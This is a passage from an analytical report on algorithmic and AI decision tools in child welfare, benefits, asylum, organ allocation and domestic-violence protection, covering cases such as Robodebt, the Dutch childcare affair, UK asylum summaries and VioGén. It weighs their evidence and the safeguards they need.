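Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children in both groups, which by itself could widen a gap measured in percentage points. But the relative gap would have been wider too, with Black children 1.36 times as likely as white children to face an investigation, compared with 1.16 times when screeners made the decisions. A blog post of the same title by the research group GroupLens (2022) gives an example of how discretion can narrow the gap. One worker checked the parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant.

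The corrected data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone made the right call for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%, measured against the tool's own target. In the corrected analysis, the screeners were slightly ahead, with 50.4% to the tool's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer stand behind the original accuracy figures and concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was more accurate.

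The table also shows that the gap in real decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced. Yet the county's review says that the tool is reducing disparities, and cites Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023), who found that the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The two findings are compatible because Rittenhouse and colleagues compared Black and white children with similar scores, whereas the table compares all Black children with all white children. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores in the mandatory range, so screeners who treat children with the same score alike will still investigate a larger share of Black children.

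Whether that is fair depends on whether the same score means the same danger for both groups. Past removals cannot show this, because they partly reflect which families the agency was already watching.

Allegheny County DHS describes the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues as independent, but two of its three authors had helped to develop the tool. An evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford University researchers compared about 31,000 children before the tool with about 20,000 between October 2019 and March 2021, a period that included the first year of the pandemic. In the later period, the county was 20% less likely to open a case after an investigation. The drop was 18.4% for reports of abuse, where the tool plays no part in the decision to investigate, so most of the change probably came from other policies. The evaluation also found fewer removals and a smaller racial gap,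 but it is hard to be sure how much the tool contributed to either.

### Trials that withheld the score

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance determines which families' scores the staff can see. Grimon and Mills ran one covering 4,681 children in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and agreed on which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could also look up a score. They did so at least 73% of the time, and always made the final decision themselves.

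The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They combined six measures, including injuries, urgent admissions and drug-related visits, into an index of harm. In the latest version of the paper (February 2026), the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. In an earlier version, the fall was 29%.

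This is the best evidence that a screening score can protect children, but it is not strong. The p-value for injuries was 0.068, so a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. The researchers had registered the six measures before the trial, but not the index that combines them. Diagnoses of confirmed maltreatment were too rare to show whether the score affected them.

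The findings on disparities are weaker still. The score appeared to cut differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by at least half, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had reported a highly significant joint result in earlier versions of the paper, but they traced it to an error in how they had used a statistical command. The summary by the county that includes Pittsburgh still lists the narrowing of hospitalisation gaps in the Colorado trial as significant. The trial also suggests that staff with access to the score investigated far fewer low-risk Black children, but only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups compared had little more than twenty children.

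With the score, the teams did not investigate more families overall or shift their attention towards families with high scores. The notes of their discussions suggest that they paid more attention to what had recently changed in a family. If the score helped, it may have done so by saving them from piecing together the family's history. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly because handing the decisions to the software was neither legal nor practical.

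Later studies point to modest effects that depend on where in the process the score appears. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical limitation in a large western county that let staff see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, the score led staff to investigate fewer low-risk reports but had no such effect on high-risk ones, and its influence faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the tools in Pittsburgh and Colorado, so this unflattering result deserves some weight.

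Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions help explain why the effects are small. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that workers noticed only very high and very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed a decision to match it.

The score had a stronger effect in Northampton County. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months and gave the scores to supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Fewer later reports may mean that the children were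 safer, but a child who has left home is also less exposed to harm there, whether or not removal was the better choice. A score that affects placements needs stronger safeguards than one that is no longer used after the first phone call, even if supervisors only consult the score in both cases, because it bears much more directly on the state's most coercive power, removing a child from home.

The Administration for Children and Families, the US federal agency responsible for child welfare, promoted these tools in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) and has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for pilots.

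### The English tests

Tests in England give more reason for caution. In 2020 the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care published tests of machine learning models it had built, using data from four local authorities, to predict outcomes such as whether a child's case would later become more serious. None met the standard for success that the centre had set in advance. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong.

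In an area where 100 children are at risk, a model with exactly those averages would flag 50 children, 20 of them correctly. Social workers would visit 30 families on a false alarm, and the model would not flag the other 80 children at risk. If staff took the absence of a flag as reassurance, those 80 could be worse off than with no model.

The English and American figures are closer than they look. A model can rank children fairly well and still give poor yes-or-no answers when the event is rare, and in the Colorado trial the agency removed only 2% of children. This is a reason to show staff a probability instead of an alarm. The English tests are more than six years old and used research models rather than a tool in daily use, so they do not show how well newer methods would perform. An authority that wants to buy a newer tool should still ask for the same two numbers: how many children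 at risk it misses, and how many of its flags are wrong.

### AI notes of a social worker's visit

Councils in Britain have meanwhile been adopting software that writes up social workers' visits and makes no predictions. A social worker records a visit, the software transcribes the recording, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note in the council's format. The social worker then corrects the note before filing it, which is the careful check that the Cambridgeshire residents wanted.

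That check is harder than it sounds, because a fluent draft can be wrong while staying close to what was said. If a mother says that her partner "hasn't been round much lately" and the draft note reads "partner no longer visits", the file omits the main risk, which is that the partner still visits. A sound recording also doesn't capture the bruise on a child's arm or the look the child gave before answering. Only the social worker can add these, and someone editing a finished draft may be less likely to notice what is missing than someone starting with a blank page.

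The manager, the court and anyone else who was not there then rely on the note as evidence, as does any software that later summarises the file. If the council has deleted the recording, nobody can check the note against it. A council should therefore keep the recording long enough for a family to dispute the note, although storing hours of conversation from people's homes creates a privacy risk.

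Language models can also search notes written by people. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about staying involved with some families for too long. They used a model running on local computers to find case notes relevant to the goals in a family's service plan. A goal might be for the children to grow up in a home where the parents handle conflict well, and the father might agree to learn to control his anger.

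The tools could help signal progress or a departure from the plan. They failed on cases whose course depended on professional judgement, where staff most wanted help. A note that a father attended six sessions is easy to find, but whether his children are still afraid of him may not appear in any one sentence.

### The barring summary tool

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under DBS guidance, employers should refer anyone they believe has caused harm or poses a future risk of it. A wrong decision by the DBS can end a teaching assistant's career or leave a dangerous person in a classroom.

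Since 2026 caseworkers have received an AI summary with these referrals. In October the DBS published an official transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The tool produces a PDF of key information, citing the source document for each point, and attaches it when a caseworker first opens a referral submitted through the online portal. According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

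The tool uses three models, all run on Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the text, a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model describes images, and Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 is used for search. None of them is trained on the referrals. The DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then roughly 140 real cases. It is now in "public beta", meaning staff use it on real cases while development continues. According to Illingworth, the DBS has published no figure for the tool's accuracy.

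About 16 triage caseworkers handle some 1,200 referrals a month, or 75 each. Each caseworker therefore receives three or four per working day and has about two hours for each. The workload alone does not prevent them from reading the evidence, at least in files of ordinary length. The danger is that a good summary makes them feel they don't need to read the rest.

The DBS's record lists five risks, one of which is that caseworkers place "undue reliance" on the summaries. The proposed remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Another risk is that a summary contains inaccuracies, omissions or unsupported conclusions. To address this, the DBS relies on citations, human verification, sample checks and two kinds of automated check. One tests whether each answer follows logically from the available evidence, and the other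 tests whether it stays within the material the search retrieved.

Neither automated check is designed to catch an omission. Imagine an 80-page referral about a teaching assistant who shouted at a pupil and grabbed his arm. Page 12 describes the incident. Page 61 is a scanned letter from a previous school, which mentions "similar concerns" about another child. The summary tool works as follows:

1. The search looks for passages about the allegation and retrieves page 12. It misses page 61, because the letter uses vague language and the scan is poor.
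2. The language model receives only the retrieved passages and writes that the assistant grabbed a pupil's arm, with a citation to page 12.
3. The automated checks compare this sentence with the retrieved passages. Page 12 supports it, so it passes.
4. The caseworker clicks on the citation, finds page 12 and sees that the sentence is correct.

Every statement in the summary is true and has a source, but the summary leaves out the most important fact in the file. The caseworker may close the case because it looks like an isolated incident.

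The source check could not detect omissions even with a better language model, because it tests only whether every fact in the summary is also among the facts that the search retrieved. A check for omissions would have to test whether every important fact in the file is also in the summary. A summary can therefore pass the source check while omitting important facts, and an empty summary would always pass.

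Illingworth argues that AI should not be used for this task at all. That goes further than the evidence requires, because caseworkers without a summary also overlook pages, and nobody has published a comparison of the two. The DBS could make one by having experienced caseworkers read complete files and list the facts that matter before they see any summary. It would then count how many of those facts the summaries leave out, and how many a caseworker misses with and without the tool. The tests on 140 real cases could have produced these figures if the DBS designed them that way.

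A caseworker who reads the summary before the file will tend to look for what the summary mentions. The DBS attaches the summary when the case opens, so caseworkers can read it first. If they read the file first, they can use the summary to check for anything they missed.

The safeguards after triage also favour the person who might be barred. If the DBS is minded to bar someone, it sends them the information against them and gives them eight weeks to respond, and they can appeal after that. If the caseworker closes the teaching assistant's case because of the missing letter, the assistant has no reason to complain, and the next pupil's parents do not know that there was a decision. The mistake will come to light only if the DBS reads the original files of closed cases.

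## Vulnerable adults: care, benefits and asylum

Most rights of challenge require the affected person to notice that a decision is wrong, work out why, collect evidence, meet a deadline and manage until somebody corrects it. Any of these steps can be impossible for an adult who needs home care, benefits or asylum. A man who needs help getting out of bed cannot do without it for a year while an appeal goes on. Someone with a severe learning disability may not understand the letter that explains the right to appeal, and a refugee who reads no English cannot check an English summary of her own words.

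Safeguards for vulnerable adults have to work even if the person does nothing. The agency should continue the service until the dispute is settled, bear the burden of showing that its decision is right, and check decisions that nobody has challenged. It may never recover the money it paid during a dispute, even if its decision was right, but this is a small loss for a government compared with the harm of a mistaken cut, which can leave a person without food or care.

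### Formulas that set hours of care

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until January 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of help they needed. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a formula set the hours. It used about 60 of the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with its own allowance of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

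Clients sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas, and the litigation exposed errors in the software. It handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, mostly too few. It also failed to account properly for diabetes. Some assessment answers were misleading too, such as when an assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee. Nurses did not know how the formula worked, so they could not correct a result that made no sense or explain it to the client.

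In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the department from using the formula on the people who had sued. It accepted that they faced irreparable harm, since some had gone without food or stayed in soiled clothes after losing care hours. It also found they were likely to win, because the department had not mentioned the formula in its public notice of the new rules. In May 2018 the trial judge struck the rule down on that ground. The courts did not rule on whether the formula was accurate, so the state could have adopted it again after a proper consultation without correcting its mistakes.

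The case took more than two years, and the clients had to find the errors themselves. A trial run would have been much quicker. The department could have applied the formula to existing clients, compared the results with the nurses' decisions and investigated every large difference, including those for people with cerebral palsy.

A federal court in Idaho went further. The state used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012 and obtained the formula through the court. Its experts found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records before building the formula, because they contained errors or made no sense. The remaining records were a poor guide to the needs of the roughly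 4,000 people in the programme.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and so violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away a benefit. The judge required the state to fix the formula and test it regularly, explain cuts properly, and ensure that participants who could not manage an appeal had a suitable person to help them. The state settled in early 2017, five years after the case began. The Idaho judgment is the better model for other places because it covers both the accuracy of the calculation and the claimant's ability to challenge it. However, proving the error took lawyers and statisticians, and hardly any of the people affected could have hired either.

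There is a reasonable case for using formulas to set care hours, because two nurses may give the same person different hours, and an articulate family may get more out of an assessor than a client who lives alone. When Australia's disability insurance agency proposed using scores to assign each person one of 400 template budgets, it wanted to narrow the gap between applicants who had good recent medical reports and those who did not (Terry Carney, in *Automated States*, ed. Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023). Critics called the plan "robo-planning" and predicted smaller and less suitable packages, and the agency shelved it in July 2021. A formula can treat similar cases consistently, but somebody still needs the power to depart from it when a person's circumstances are unusual.

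### Robodebt

Australia's income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, a government programme known as Robodebt compared past benefit payments with annual income figures from the tax office. If someone did not supply their fortnightly earnings, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. This average is accurate only for people whose pay never changes, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

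Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. Assume, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. He correctly receives the full A$500 for each fortnight he is out of work, or A$6,500 in all.

The tax office's figure for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. That is A$900 above the threshold, so the software cuts his entitlement by A$450, to A$50. It does this for all 13 fortnights he spent on benefit and calculates a debt of A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

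He then had to prove it, often with payslips that were several years old, from employers that might have closed. Before Robodebt, officials would often have asked the employer for the records. The government had the power to obtain the evidence but left the job to people much less able to do it.

Tribunal members conducting independent merits reviews found that averaging could not prove a debt. Carney, who sat on the tribunal and made some of those rulings, argues that merits review failed because the government "gamed" it. The department did not appeal the rulings it lost, so they stayed unpublished, and it kept using the same method to raise debts against everyone else. According to Carney, the tribunal corrected only one in 2,000 robodebts, and only for people with the resources to pursue a case. The department's own review officers had little time and concentrated on basic points, such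 as whether the claimant had a partner.

The government stopped calculating debts by averaging in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. It had raised such debts for more than four years. Refunds began in 2020, a class action settlement followed in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

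Testing the calculation on a few dozen people whose fortnightly pay was already known would have exposed the flaw before the launch. If the agency had been required to publish each tribunal defeat and either appeal or change its method, one person's successful appeal would have led to a remedy for everyone. The agency could also have talked to people before it billed them. Carney contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare programme where case officers explained how they had worked out the student's income and let the student correct it immediately.

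### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt miscalculated what people owed. In the Netherlands, software helped select which families to investigate, and officials and courts then applied a rule that ruined many of them.

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by the risk that they contained errors. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why they had scored highly. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, since nationality does not show whether someone has filled in a form correctly.

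A high score led only to a check, so the model alone does not explain the large repayment demands that followed. If parents had missed a signature or could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could therefore leave a family owing tens of thousands. A separate anti-fraud team also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their clients, even without evidence against individual parents.

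Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without knowing which document was missing. They could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule. By then, some families had been in debt for more than five years. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensation has taken years longer.

Comparing the model's selections by nationality, and also checking a random sample of other applications, would have exposed the unequal treatment early, but it would not have stopped the disproportionate debts. Parents needed a rule limiting repayment to the amount they had received in error, or judges willing to interpret the law that way, because an appeal gives little protection if the tribunal applies the same harsh rule as the official.

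### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The AI tools now used for UK asylum claims generate text that an official reads before deciding whether to grant someone protection. They do not produce a score or a debt, so a court has no calculation to check.

An asylum seeker explains in an interview why they fear persecution. The transcript can exceed 50 pages, and the official who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview. That official must weigh everything material in the account, along with information about conditions in the country the person fled. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript, and the Asylum Policy Search tool answers the official's questions using the Home Office's notes on each country. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, both tools run on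 OpenAI's GPT-4o. The search tool reached all decision-makers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

The output of either tool can mislead by leaving something out, as can the DBS's summaries of barring referrals. For example, if a country note says that people can usually move to another city for safety, but that women without male relatives cannot, an answer that omits the exception could cause a widow's claim to fail.

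The Home Office tested both tools between May and December 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found about the same share satisfactory with and without the tools.

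Specialists read every summary before officials could use it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the pilot could not show what happens when an official receives a bad summary. The finding that decision quality stayed the same applies to summaries that a specialist had approved, and in normal use no specialist reads them first.

Two other figures from the pilot are weak evidence because the surveys were small. The Home Office reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but this apparently comes from a survey with 26 replies, so it represents about six people. For the search tool, 5% of 39 respondents, or two people, were not confident that it was accurate, and the Home Office did not report a measured error rate. It acknowledged that the pilots were small, that the units taking part were not representative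 and that the data were self-reported, and it recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the responsible minister repeated the pilot figures in an answer given a week before the summary tool went live (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

### Error rates since the rollout

Newer figures are less reassuring. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of the 56 reviewed failed, or about 15% of the original 203.

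The Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of cases. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), a report by the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), an information service for immigration lawyers, says this percentage is based on an estimated 70,000 cases processed in the period. Even at that small share, the 203 summaries are enough to place the first-stage failure rate between roughly 16% and 28%, if the Home Office chose them at random. The greater problem is that nobody checks the other summaries before officials use them.

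The failure rates from the pilot and the later test are not directly comparable, because the two appear to treat missing information differently. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Home Office disclosure from September, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score does not make it fail. A reviewer might still fail a summary with a serious omission as not useful. But the pilot removed summaries with missing information, so the later test appears more lenient on the error that is hardest for an official to notice.

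Officials can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That seems too few for a 22% failure rate, unless officials overlook most of the errors or don't report them. During the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact appeared, which makes checking slow. EIN reports that a minister confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had stopped.

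### The legal opinion and the government's reply

In March 2026 the Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The barristers accept that using AI summaries as an aid does not make an asylum decision irrational if the official properly considers the whole transcript and the country information. On the facts they had, they also did not think that officials were handing their decisions over to the software.

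The barristers are concerned about officials who rely on the summary instead of the transcript. These officials may miss a relevant fact or act on a false one, and either mistake can make a decision unlawful. The European Convention on Human Rights also requires a rigorous assessment before a state sends someone to a place where they may face torture. The barristers doubt that relying on summaries would meet that standard without strong safeguards, because important facts could be overlooked. They add that the Home Office has a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and bias properly before relying on them.

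The barristers argue that, as a matter of fairness, asylum seekers have a right to know that AI is helping to process their claim and how, and to see the summary it produces. In their view, not telling claimants is "likely to be unlawful". The claimant is best placed to notice that a summary has left out an arrest or confused two dates. According to Illingworth, claimants can currently correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary made from it.

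*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, describes the opinion as finding the tools themselves likely unlawful. The barristers' conclusion is narrower, because it depends on how officials use the tools and on what the Home Office had made public. The opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, and no court has ruled on it.

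The government responds that people still make the decisions. Norris told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted. A Home Office spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that the department monitors them and will publish updated evaluations.

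Alsherif and Deen, however, write that officials do not have to verify the AI's output against the original material. Both statements can be true, because an official may have to read the transcript without having to compare it with the summary line by line. But the reply does not explain where the time saving comes from. The Home Office measured the 23 minutes as time spent reviewing the transcript, so officials who used the tool either read less of it or read it faster. Faster reading might be harmless if the summary helps them follow a confusing account. The pilot did not test whether they still noticed the same facts.

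Officials' working conditions make full reading less likely. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the independent borders inspector's report, found that 84% of the decision-makers who answered a survey thought senior managers put quantity first. Inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office's own figure was 62% and its target was 75%. The inspector also found that the search tool's reliability varied, and that some staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot without permission in decision letters and interviews.

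Almost all of this came before the summary tool's rollout, so the tool did not cause it. The findings could support using AI, since a good summary might help an exhausted official find the important parts of a long transcript. But they also mean that the human check the government relies on was already failing often.

A better tool could reduce the conflict between speed and care. The barristers suggest software that labels or indexes the transcript, so that an official looking for mentions of torture can go straight to them. An index can miss a passage too, but it sends the official to the claimant's own words. With the existing tool, the Home Office could show the summary to the claimant and their lawyer before the decision, with an interpreter where necessary. Some claimants have no lawyer and may be too frightened to object, so specialists should also compare a random sample of summaries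 with the full transcripts and fail any that omit an important fact.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the testing is adequate. On 8 June, the ICO ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could lawfully withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilots. The borders inspector is reportedly considering whether to investigate the tools.

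For now, the main remedy comes after a refusal. An asylum seeker can ordinarily appeal to a tribunal, which considers the claim itself. They still have to make their case for protection, but they do not have to prove that the AI made a mistake, or even know that the Home Office used it. This puts them in a much better position than the families in Idaho and the workers billed by Robodebt. But appeals are slow. EIN reported in April 2025 that asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average.

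The Home Office can also withdraw a refusal before the hearing. Of the refusals it withdrew after a pre-appeal review in 2024, 74% were wrong or partly flawed. At the time of the inspection, the Home Office could not tell its decision-making units the outcomes of appeals against their decisions, because it had changed computer systems. An official might never learn that a tribunal had overturned their refusal, and could keep making the same mistake.

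## Life-or-death decisions: medical priority, diagnosis and protection from violence

A tribunal can restore a disability benefit or reverse an asylum refusal, but it cannot help a patient who has died on a waiting list or a woman whose husband killed her after the police sent her home. An inquest may explain the mistake, and a court may award the family compensation. To prevent the death, someone has to catch the error before the decision takes effect or within minutes afterwards. There may be months to do this for a patient on a transplant list, perhaps one night after a report of domestic violence, and sometimes less than an hour in an emergency department.

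### How the UK chooses who is offered a liver

Until 2018, most donated livers in the UK went first to the transplant centre serving the donor's area, and the doctors there chose which of their patients received them. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, replaced that choice with a national formula for livers from donors declared brain-dead. Doctors still choose who receives livers from donors who died after their heart stopped, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

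For each patient on the main waiting list, the formula estimates how long they would live over the next five years without a transplant and how long they would live over the same period with this particular liver. The difference, in days, is the Transplant Benefit Score. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains. Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the statistical models from national transplant records, then simulated the scheme on patients whose records they had held back, as described in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

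When a liver becomes available, the scheme works roughly as follows:

1. Patients who will not live long without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. A few small groups follow, such as patients with hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer.
2. If none of them takes the liver, the software usually sends it to adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. One time in ten, chosen at random, it sends the liver to patients with less typical conditions instead.
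3. The adult with the highest benefit score receives the offer by name, and their transplant centre accepts or declines it.
4. If the centre declines, the offer passes down the list. If everyone declines, centres can take the liver for any patient they choose.

Transplant centres often decline livers they are offered, and one patient received 34 offers in seven and a half years. Doctors therefore have a real veto over livers the score assigns to their patients, but they cannot claim one for a patient they believe the score has ranked too low.

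### Why younger patients rank lower

Researchers tested how the score treats age using the records of people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. They combined these with synthetic data and calculated scores for 1,808 patients who were ill enough to join the list. The older and younger patients had equally severe disease on the standard blood-test measure, but their median results were far apart:

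| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the first row. The formula predicts that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant, so they appear to gain more from one. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to join the list, while many younger patients had to become dangerously ill first. The American and continental European systems studied did not prioritise by age.

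The five-year limit adds to the effect. Suppose a woman of 30 would live two years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a man of 65 would live six months without and 12 years with. She would gain 28 years and he would gain 11.5. But the formula counts only the first five years, so her gain is scored as three years and his as 4.5, and he gets the liver.

This result can reasonably be defended, because he is predicted to die soon without the liver, while she may live long enough to receive another. Deaths on the waiting list also evened out across age groups after the scheme began. But the defence holds only if that prediction is right, and the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted it. For example, doctors may already have given livers to many of the sickest patients, so the records do not show how soon those patients would have died without a transplant.

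Even a perfect prediction would not settle whether to favour the person closest to death or the person with the most years to gain. Someone made that choice by setting a five-year limit, which a patient could easily mistake for a medical fact.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the weights in the scheme's formula in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. It has also given priority to people with acute-on-chronic liver failure, in which a patient with long-term liver disease suddenly develops organ failure. The British Liver Trust (2024), a patients' charity, reported that these patients are often young adults and that 70% of them used to die within 28 days. The priority helps some young patients, but only 96 people had joined the list in this category by September 2025. The review describes no change aimed at age itself or at the five-year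 limit.

It is hard to tell whether the scheme saves lives overall. Before it began, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The yearly figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%, and survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the formula's effect.

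### VioGén and the protection of women in Spain

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to decide how much protection a woman needs after she reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers enter the complaint immediately and fill in a risk form, as El Cronista's *Violencia machista* describes. Before the recent revision, the form had 35 questions, covering the violence, including weapons and threats; the man's jealousy, criminal record and drug use; and the woman's circumstances, such as whether she was pregnant, had children or had said she was leaving him.

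The software turned the answers into one of five risk levels: "not appreciated" (no risk found), low, medium, high and extreme. The level determined the protection, from occasional contact at the lowest level to constant guarding at the highest. Officers could raise the level if they thought it was too low, and they repeated the assessment as the case went on.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that officers kept the software's suggested risk level about 95% of the time. This suggests automation bias but does not prove it, because the officers themselves answer the questions that determine the level. An officer who thinks a man is dangerous will probably fill in the form accordingly, and the level will then match the officer's own view. A better test would be how often officers raised the level in cases that later turned violent.

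The newspaper also reported that 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had a rating of low or no risk. One of them was Lobna Hemid, who lived near Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022, and he stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

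Despite these deaths, the ratings can still help police decide whom to protect first, but a low rating is a bad reason to send a woman home without help. Suppose that nine in ten women receive one of the two lowest ratings and that 55% of the killings occur among them. A woman with a higher rating is then about seven times as likely to be killed as a woman with a low one, even though she gets more protection. But more than half of the deaths still occur in the group that gets the least police attention.

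The data used to judge the system may also understate the danger. Police records show less repeat violence against women born abroad, and Martínez, García and colleagues asked whether these women were safer or returned to the police less often. They found that, from 2015 to 2021, there were five times as many killings after an earlier complaint among women born abroad as among women born in Spain. The finding concerns only the most extreme violence, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a woman is safe because she has not complained again. A woman who fears deportation or speaks little Spanish may never make the second complaint that would show the first rating was wrong. Child protection scores have the same weakness when they count a child as safe because nobody reported the family again.

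One response was a separate scale for homicide risk, since the warning signs for a killing differ from those for a repeat assault. VioGén can now mark a case as of "special relevance", a category that appears in the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025). The software then adds a document to the police file recommending that the judge and prosecutor obtain a forensic expert's assessment. It does the same for some cases with children at risk.

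The revised system, VioGén 2, has been running since October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The trade union CCOO lists automatic alerts and the removal of the "not appreciated" level among the main changes. Every woman whose case the police assess now has at least a low rating.

Removing that level is sensible, because an officer who has spent an hour with a frightened woman cannot establish that she faces no risk. But a new label protects her only if it brings more contact. The police were already following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3% more than a year earlier, as El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports. If the number of officers does not grow too, women rated "low" risk could get as little contact as those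 previously rated "not appreciated".

### Microsoft's test of diagnosis

A diagnosis is easier to check than a prediction from the liver score or VioGén, because it concerns what is already wrong with someone rather than what will happen to them. On simulated cases, AI now diagnoses much more accurately than individual generalist doctors.

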